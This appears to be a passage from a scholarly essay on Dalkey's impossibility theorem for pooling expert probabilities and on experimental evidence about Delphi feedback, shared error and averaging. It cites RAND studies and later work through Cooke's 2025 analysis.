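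The axiomatic approach starts with a list of properties that a good rule should have and looks for rules that have them. Dalkey noted that Delphi researchers had not yet used it. One obvious property is unanimity: if all members give the same answer, the group should report that answer. The usual averages satisfy this, but the probabilistic approach does not, since it turns five individual reports of 2/3 into a group estimate of 32/33. Dalkey took this as a sign that intuition was a poor guide to choosing axioms.

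His impossibility theorem doesn't need unanimity. Let *R* be the list of the members' probabilities for an event *A*, and *S* the list of their probabilities for *B* if *A* happens. *R* × *S* multiplies the lists member by member, which gives each member's probability that both happen. The rule *G* should satisfy four postulates:

- **P1:** *G*(*R*) lies between 0 and 1.
- **P2:** *G*(1 − *R*) = 1 − *G*(*R*), so the group's probabilities for *A* and not-*A* add up to 1.
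- **P3:** *G*(*R* × *S*) = *G*(*R*) × *G*(*S*), so the group can multiply probabilities as its members do.
- **P4:** The group's estimate depends on every member's answer.

No rule satisfies all four. Dalkey sketched the argument in the chapter. He had already published the proof in a 1972 RAND paper, *An Impossibility Theorem for Group Probability Functions*.

Suppose one expert gives *A* a probability of 0.8 and *B* given *A* a probability of 0.5, while another gives 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the ordinary averages, 0.5 and 0.7, gives a probability of 0.35 that both events happen. But the experts' own probabilities that both happen are 0.40 and 0.18, which average 0.29, so the ordinary average breaks P3.

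The geometric mean satisfies P3. It gives 0.4 for *A* and 0.67 for *B* given *A*, and their product, 0.27, is also the geometric mean of 0.40 and 0.18. But it also gives 0.4 for not-*A*, so the probabilities of *A* and not-*A* add up to 0.8, which breaks P2.

The general proof is short. Suppose two events cannot both happen, and the members' probabilities for them are *R* and *S*. Neither event happens only if the first fails and then the second fails too, so for each member

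1 − (*R* + *S*) = (1 − *R*) × [1 − *S*/(1 − *R*)]

Applying P2 and P3 to this equation gives *G*(*R* + *S*) = *G*(*R*) + *G*(*S*). An additive rule with values between 0 and 1 must be a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1.

Suppose one expert considers an event certain and all the others consider it impossible. The group's probability for the event equals that expert's weight, *w*. The experts' probabilities are all ones and zeros, so squaring them leaves them unchanged, and P3 therefore requires *w* = *w*². Every weight must then be 0 or 1, so one expert has all the weight, which P4 rules out.

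### Which postulate does the damage

Dalkey did not accept "a mere impossibility theorem" as a reason to give up group probabilities. He compared them to zero, which mathematicians kept even though dividing by it leads to contradictions. They ruled out the division, and he thought groups should likewise keep their probabilities and avoid the manipulations that lead to contradictions.

The advice is sensible, because the contradictions can cost the group money. Suppose the group in the example trades bets at its ordinary averages: 0.50 for not-*A*, 0.70 for *B* given *A*, and 0.29 for both events. A bettor can sell the group a $1 bet on *B* for 70 cents, with a refund if *A* does not happen. The bettor can also buy two bets from the group, one that pays $1 if both events happen, for 29 cents, and one that pays 70 cents if *A* does not happen, for 35 cents. The payouts from these two bets cover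 whatever the bettor owes on the first, so the bettor keeps 6 cents in every case.

To avoid this, the group can average the probabilities of the basic outcomes once and calculate everything else from those averages. The probability that both events occur is then 0.29, the probability of *A* is 0.50, and the probability of *B* given *A* is 0.29/0.50 = 0.58. Dietrich and List (2013) developed a general version of this idea, in which a group first pools its opinions on "basic" events and the results constrain the rest.

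P1 follows from P2 and P3, so it adds no restriction of its own. Dropping P2 allows the geometric mean, dropping P3 allows the ordinary average, and dropping P4 allows a single expert to decide. P3 looks the most doubtful. It makes the group's probability for *B* given *A* depend only on the members' probabilities for *B* given *A*. But if *A* happens, the expert who gave it 0.8 has forecast better than the one who gave it 0.2, and may deserve more weight on *B*. The figure of 0.58 reflects this by weighting the two experts' answers of 0.5 and 0.9 in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2.

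Giving up P3 has a drawback too. If the group learns that *A* has happened and averages its members' new opinions, it gets 0.70, although it had earlier given 0.58 as the probability if *A* happened. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) extended the betting arguments about individual consistency to groups and concluded that a group should update its probabilities as a consistent individual does. They explored two kinds of rules that allow this, one using fixed priors and the other using geometric averaging.

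The rescaled geometric mean passes this test in the example. If the group pools the experts' probabilities for the three outcomes "both", "*A* only" and "not *A*", its probability of *B* given *A* is 0.75. It gets the same result if it waits until *A* happens and then pools the experts' new opinions. But the group's probability of *A* depends on how the organizer divides up the outcomes. It is 0.47 with these three outcomes and 0.50 with only "*A*" and "not *A*".

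The problem comes from an assumption that Dalkey did not list, which is that one formula turns the members' probabilities for an event into the group's probability, whatever the event is and whatever else could happen. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* called this the "context-free" assumption and rejected it as unreasonable. The rescaled geometric mean doesn't meet it, because its result also depends on the other possible outcomes. The probabilistic approach doesn't either, because five reports of 2/3 give different group probabilities under different priors. The theorem rules out a universal formula, but not a consistent theory of group probability that takes account of the event.

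Later work on axioms did not single out one best rule. Abramson required that the group's probabilities add up to 1, that the group's probability for each event depend only on the probabilities members gave that event, not on who gave them, and that the group adopt any opinion its members all share. Only the ordinary average satisfies all three requirements when there are at least three possible events. According to Abramson, Dalkey proved nearly the same result in 1977, two years after recommending the geometric mean for the logarithmic score.

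*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) already covered proposals varied enough to need a taxonomy and an annotated bibliography. Genest also found that two other appealing axioms together lead to a rule that ignores all but one of the opinions. *Opinion Pooling*, a more recent survey, still covers several families of rules, including imprecise probabilities, which let a group report a range instead of a single number.

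Since the axioms conflict, the choice between rules has to rest partly on performance. Seaver (1976), in *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making*, observed that the mathematical rules with the best theoretical support usually needed inputs that nobody could supply. He recommended choosing by the observed quality of the group's judgments, though there was little evidence yet. Dalkey similarly argued that performance matters at least as much as consistency, and called this the Emerson Principle, after Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark about foolish consistency.

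### Dalkey's conservative choice

At the end of the 1975 chapter, Dalkey described two attitudes to combining estimates. The conservative one is that expert judgment is erratic and full of random error, so the theory of errors is preferable because it guarantees the group an advantage over its average member. The other is that training and computer aids can make experts reasonably realistic, so it would be worth finding priors and estimating dependence to use the more powerful probabilistic methods.

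Dalkey leaned towards the conservative attitude because of "gaping holes in our knowledge of the estimation process". There were doubts about realism curves, and nobody had studied how dependent experts' estimates were on one another, or whether anonymity or choosing experts at random reduced that dependence. He also thought the theory of errors fitted the existing data on numerical estimates better than any other approach, though it could not explain why groups showed such large biases.

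Dalkey's choice was reasonable given what he knew. As the example of the five experts shows, an organizer who cannot measure dependence risks losing more by overstating a group's confidence than by understating it. But Dalkey considered the question open and called for extensive experiments to fill the gaps.

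## Experiments on how estimates are distributed and how accurate groups are

The data behind Dalkey's preference for the theory of errors came largely from experiments that he and five colleagues ran at RAND in the spring and summer of 1968. In his 1969 memorandum, Dalkey described 14 groups of 11 to 30 paid students, most of them from UCLA. The memorandum's summary gives totals of 10 experiments and about 13,000 answers, but its main text gives 11 experiments and close to 5,000 answers on each of several rounds.

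A typical session had 20 questions from almanacs, such as how many suicides the United States reported in 1967. Dalkey wanted questions that the students could not answer from memory but could estimate from other things they knew. Between rounds, the students saw the group's median and its quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

### The shape of the first answers

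Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. To find the shape of the distribution, Dalkey took the logarithms of the first answers from 12 groups, rescaled them so that every question had the same mean and standard deviation, and pooled them. The pooled logarithms were close to normally distributed, so the answers were close to lognormal.

The pooled curve is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because pooling can hide differences between questions. If the logarithms of the answers had a long upper tail on half the questions and a long lower tail on the other half, the pooled curve could still be symmetrical. On single questions, Dalkey could say only that the answers were compatible with a lognormal distribution.

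The students also differed widely in accuracy. Over 20 questions, the best were off by an average factor of about 1.6 and the worst by about 8. Much of this variation was due to luck. When the researchers randomly assigned the recorded answers to imaginary students, they got a similar range of scores, except that the real group had more very inaccurate members. Twenty questions were therefore too few to identify the best estimators reliably.

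To study group size, the researchers drew random groups from the recorded answers. The average error of the median fell as the groups grew and was still falling at 29 members, the largest size they tried. The medians of two separate groups also agreed more closely as both groups grew. All these groups came from the same pool of students, so the results show how well a larger group removes random error, but not whether a more varied group would remove errors that the students shared.

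### Error, spread and shared error

Dalkey found only a weak relation between how closely a group's members agreed and how accurate the group was. He compared the log error of each group's median with the standard deviation of the logarithms of its answers. Across single questions, the correlation was 0.26, so differences in spread accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in error.

But when he averaged the errors of questions with similar spreads, the averages lay close to a straight line through the origin, so questions with twice the spread had about twice the average error. The pattern was clear for batches but weak for single questions because averaging removes the scatter between individual questions.

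The students' ratings of their own competence did not identify a more accurate subgroup, but the group's average rating for a question helped to predict the group's error. Among the questions with the highest average ratings, the error was 0.14 (a factor of about 1.15) when the spread was below 0.5, and 1.58 (a factor of about 4.8) when the spread was 1.5 or more.

The errors were still about three times as large as they would be if 14 people's answers scattered independently around the truth. In that case, the median would miss by about a quarter of the standard deviation, on average. Dalkey found that the ratio of error to spread was roughly constant across questions.

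A natural explanation is that the students shared part of their error. Suppose each person's error on the logarithmic scale has a personal part and a shared part, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of *n* answers is then √(0.5² + 1/*n*).

| People | Typical error without shared error | Typical error with shared error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
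| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 29 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

With a shared error of 0.5, a group of 14 has half the typical error of one person, but no group, however large, can bring it below 0.5. The constant ratio in Dalkey's data also implies that shared error was larger on questions where people disagreed more.

There is direct evidence of one shared error, a tendency to guess too low. *Group Judgment Technology*, a research plan for a later project that Dalkey led, reported that using the 63rd percentile of the answers instead of the median reduced the log error by about 30 percent on average. On a bell curve, the 63rd percentile is about a third of a standard deviation above the median. The correction came from almanac-style experiments, and Dalkey's team had no established theory of why it worked.

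As another explanation for the high ratio, the memorandum suggests that each student may have had a range of possible values in mind and reported only the middle, so the spread of the answers understated their uncertainty. In two experiments, Dalkey asked for a low, a middle and a high estimate and added the students' ranges together. The combined distributions were three times as wide as the spread of single answers, almost exactly enough to account for the excess error.

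However, this doesn't remove the shared error. If the students' errors had been independent and three times as large, their single answers would have been three times as spread out. The wider ranges suggest that the students judged realistically how wrong they might be, but averaging their middle estimates would still leave most of the group's error.

### What feedback changed

After one round of feedback, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80. In each of the 11 groups compared, at least as many medians improved as got worse. Groups that answered again without seeing a summary did not improve, so the gain did not come from answering a second time alone.

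Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that feedback lowered the average error of their control groups by only 4 or 5 percent.

Spread fell much more. Dalkey had already noted in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that it usually shrank on every round. In the memorandum he concluded that the students had converged too much, because their accuracy had not increased as much as their agreement. When Dalkey and Brown tested forecasts, the error-to-spread ratio rose on 29 of 32 questions, by a median factor of 1.8. Anyone who judges a Delphi forecast by how closely the panel agrees on the last round is therefore likely to be overconfident.

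To explain the improvement, Dalkey distinguished "holdouts", the students who kept their first answers, from "swingers", who changed theirs. The holdouts tended to be more accurate. Suppose the truth is 100, the holdouts' geometric mean is 80, and an equal number of swingers have a geometric mean of 20. The group's geometric mean is 40. If the swingers move up to 30, the group's estimate rises to 49, although nobody has learned anything new about the question.

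The pull of the median explains an improvement in the geometric mean but not in the median itself, because the median stays where it is if people move towards it without crossing it. Dalkey therefore proposed that a weaker "pull of the true" also acted on estimates. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to move more. Dalkey thought feedback might bring out knowledge that students hadn't used.

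Dalkey and Brown's figures suggest another explanation for the almanac questions. They listed 148 medians that changed after feedback:

| First median | Almanac: improved | Almanac: got worse | Forecasts: improved | Forecasts: got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 78 | 32 | 31 | 10 |
| Too high | 10 | 28 | 14 | 4 |

Leaving aside any medians that moved past the true answer, the almanac medians rose 71 percent of the time when they started too low and 74 percent of the time when they started too high. So whether they rose or fell hardly depended on where the true answer was. They usually improved because most started too low and most rose.

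Among the forecasts, by contrast, about three-quarters of the medians that started too low rose, and about three-quarters of those that started too high fell. This fits Dalkey's idea of a pull towards the truth better, although only 18 of the forecast medians that changed had started too high. Dalkey and Brown could not explain the difference.

### Students, bankers and Sackman's critique

Dalkey and Brown designed their experiment to test whether results from almanac questions carried over to forecasts. They asked 151 UCLA students, in eight groups, to forecast economic, demographic and political figures up to about six months ahead. They later found satisfactory answers for 32 of the 40 questions.

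For students, at least, forecasting did not seem to be a very different task from answering almanac questions. The distribution of forecasts was again close to lognormal, and the average group error was again about 1, or a factor of 2.7. Spread correlated more strongly with error, at 0.63 compared with 0.39 for almanac questions. The error-to-spread ratio was probably somewhat higher, because the errors were about the same size but the answers were less spread out.

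The results for experts were less reassuring. Brockhoff's *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* reports a 1973 experiment with 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany. Delphi groups of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people used computer terminals to answer questions about interest rates, share prices and similar matters. Half the questions concerned facts roughly six months old, and half required forecasts for about the next six months.

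After three rounds, the group of seven had the smallest typical error on facts (7 percent) and the largest on forecasts (43 percent). The group of 11 had the largest on facts (23 percent) and the smallest on forecasts (10 percent). Within the groups, people who did well on facts did not reliably do well on forecasts, and the correlation was negative in three of four groups. Delphi did better than face-to-face discussion on facts but worse on forecasts.

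Brockhoff concluded that factual questions were not a suitable way to identify good forecasters or good forecasting procedures. He also found no general benefit from larger groups, but that result is less convincing because he had only one Delphi group of each size, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of the particular people and questions. Correlations within such small groups are also unreliable.

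The size of the errors may matter more for Dalkey's theory. The bankers were usually off by a fraction of the true value, while the students' medians were off by an average factor of about 2.7. For errors of 10 or 20 percent, a lognormal curve looks much like a normal curve, and the geometric mean is close to the ordinary average. Dalkey's case for working with ratios is therefore strongest when people know very little.

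RAND itself published the harshest attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman judged Delphi by the standards of social experimentation, test design and sampling, and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires and experiments, except perhaps as an informal way to generate ideas.

Some of the RAND evidence was weak. In one comparison, the Delphi median was more accurate than a discussion group's consensus on 13 of 20 questions, but Dalkey acknowledged that this could easily be due to chance. In another, discussion after a round of feedback made nine medians better and eight worse. His conclusion that discussion usually harms accuracy depended on combining these results with another researcher's study, whose results were also mixed.

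Later research partly answers Sackman's criticism. In their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi beat simple averages of independent answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But they found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured methods. They also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original in important ways, such as the expertise of the panel and the kind of feedback, so success in the laboratory does not validate every Delphi study.

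In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, Graefe assigned 227 people to 44 groups and asked them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and as accurate on the other eight.

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, had ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, estimate probabilities using five procedures, ranging from no interaction to full discussion. An equally weighted average of the first answers generally scored as well as the probabilities given after interaction, and it was clearly better calibrated than the individuals. Interaction made the probabilities more extreme but less realistic, much as feedback in the RAND experiments increased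 agreement more than accuracy.

Averaging is less accurate when everyone errs in the same direction. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* describes four sales forecasting tasks in which existing work groups used Delphi and three other methods. All four methods were more accurate than averaging the members' biased forecasts. Exchanging information may help a group correct a shared error that averaging would preserve.

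### Does social influence help?

Delphi's feedback can spread knowledge, but it can also make people's errors more alike. Rowe and Wright, in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), criticized earlier research on whether such techniques work and called for a new direction. Researchers could study who changes their answers and why. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté proposed in 1987 that less knowledgeable members move towards the group's median while more knowledgeable ones keep their answers. This resembles Dalkey's account of holdouts and swingers.

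Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues posed an influential challenge in 2011. They asked people for five successive estimates of quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Participants saw a summary of their group's answers on some questions, every answer on others, and none on the rest. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that feedback made people agree more and feel more confident without making them more accurate.

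Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, designed a follow-up with 16 questions and 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students answered twice on their own. In the other two, groups of eight to ten discussed each question online for 90 seconds before answering again, and students were paid for either individual or group accuracy.

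Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question, while those who discussed the questions improved on 12 of the 16 in both group conditions. Gürçay and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2011 data with more powerful statistical tests, using plain distance from the truth instead of log error. They found that social influence had helped there too.

These tests show that individuals became more accurate, but they don't show that the group's median did. The median is at least as close to the truth as half the group's answers, so people can improve on average just by moving towards it. In Gürçay and colleagues' own model, each person's second answer is only a mixture of their first answer and the group's first median, with more weight on the first answer if the person is confident. The model predicted more accurate individual answers on nearly every question, even though it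 gives the group no new information.

Gürçay and colleagues also concluded that group estimates improved, and the discussions may have contributed information. The most accurate member usually changed less than the others, as Parenté and Anderson-Parenté had proposed. But Gürçay and colleagues cite Rowe and Wright's 1996 paper as evidence that confidence and accuracy are only weakly related, so confidence can't be relied on to keep accurate members from changing their estimates. Wright and Rowe later argued in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changing one's mind after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate in a varied group that protects minority opinions.

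Even after discussion, the groups did worse than their most accurate first-round member. This is a hard standard to meet, because the researchers identified that member separately for each question after checking the answers, and with eight to ten people guessing, someone will often be close by luck.

### Averaging the estimates of real experts

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, tested averaging on a much larger set of expert judgments. He used data from 40 panels, in which 698 experts had estimated 586 quantities from their own fields whose true values were known or later became known. The experts gave a median for each quantity, and a low and a high value meant to enclose the truth 90 percent of the time.

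Cooke measured each error as a fraction of the true value. Averaging the experts' medians, rather than picking an expert at random, reduced the mean error by only 0.009 per panel, or 0.9% of the true value. The mean error itself was more than 23,000 times the true value.

This poor result for the ordinary average does not apply to the geometric mean. On Cooke's scale, a positive estimate that is too low has an error of at most 1, while one that is too high can have an error in the thousands. Suppose the truth is 100 and three experts say 10, 50 and 100,000. Their ordinary average is 33,353, with an error of 332.5, hardly better than the experts' average error of 333.5. Their geometric mean is 368, with an error of 2.7.

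Cooke's evidence of dependence between experts is a more general problem for averaging. He recorded where each true value fell within each expert's distribution and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If their errors on the logarithmic scale had the same correlation and were equally large, averaging the estimates of a typical panel of about 17 experts would be only as accurate as averaging those of between two and three independent experts. The shared error would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the personal errors, compared with 0.5 in the illustration above. Experts on the same panel also erred in the same direction much more often than independent experts would, which leaves less error for averaging to cancel.

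Cooke concluded that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts rather than larger groups. When he picked the expert on each panel whose stated ranges best matched the true values, the average error fell to 6.3. That comparison favors the chosen experts, because he used the same questions to select them and to measure their errors.

The method of combining the experts' answers mattered at least as much. In an earlier analysis of 49 panels, Cooke and two colleagues found an average error of 1,472 when they averaged the experts' medians. When they gave every expert's whole distribution equal weight and took the median of the combined distribution, the error was 3.8. Giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2. Much of the improvement probably came from limiting the effect of wild answers, since each expert, however far off, contributes only an equal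 share to an equally weighted distribution.
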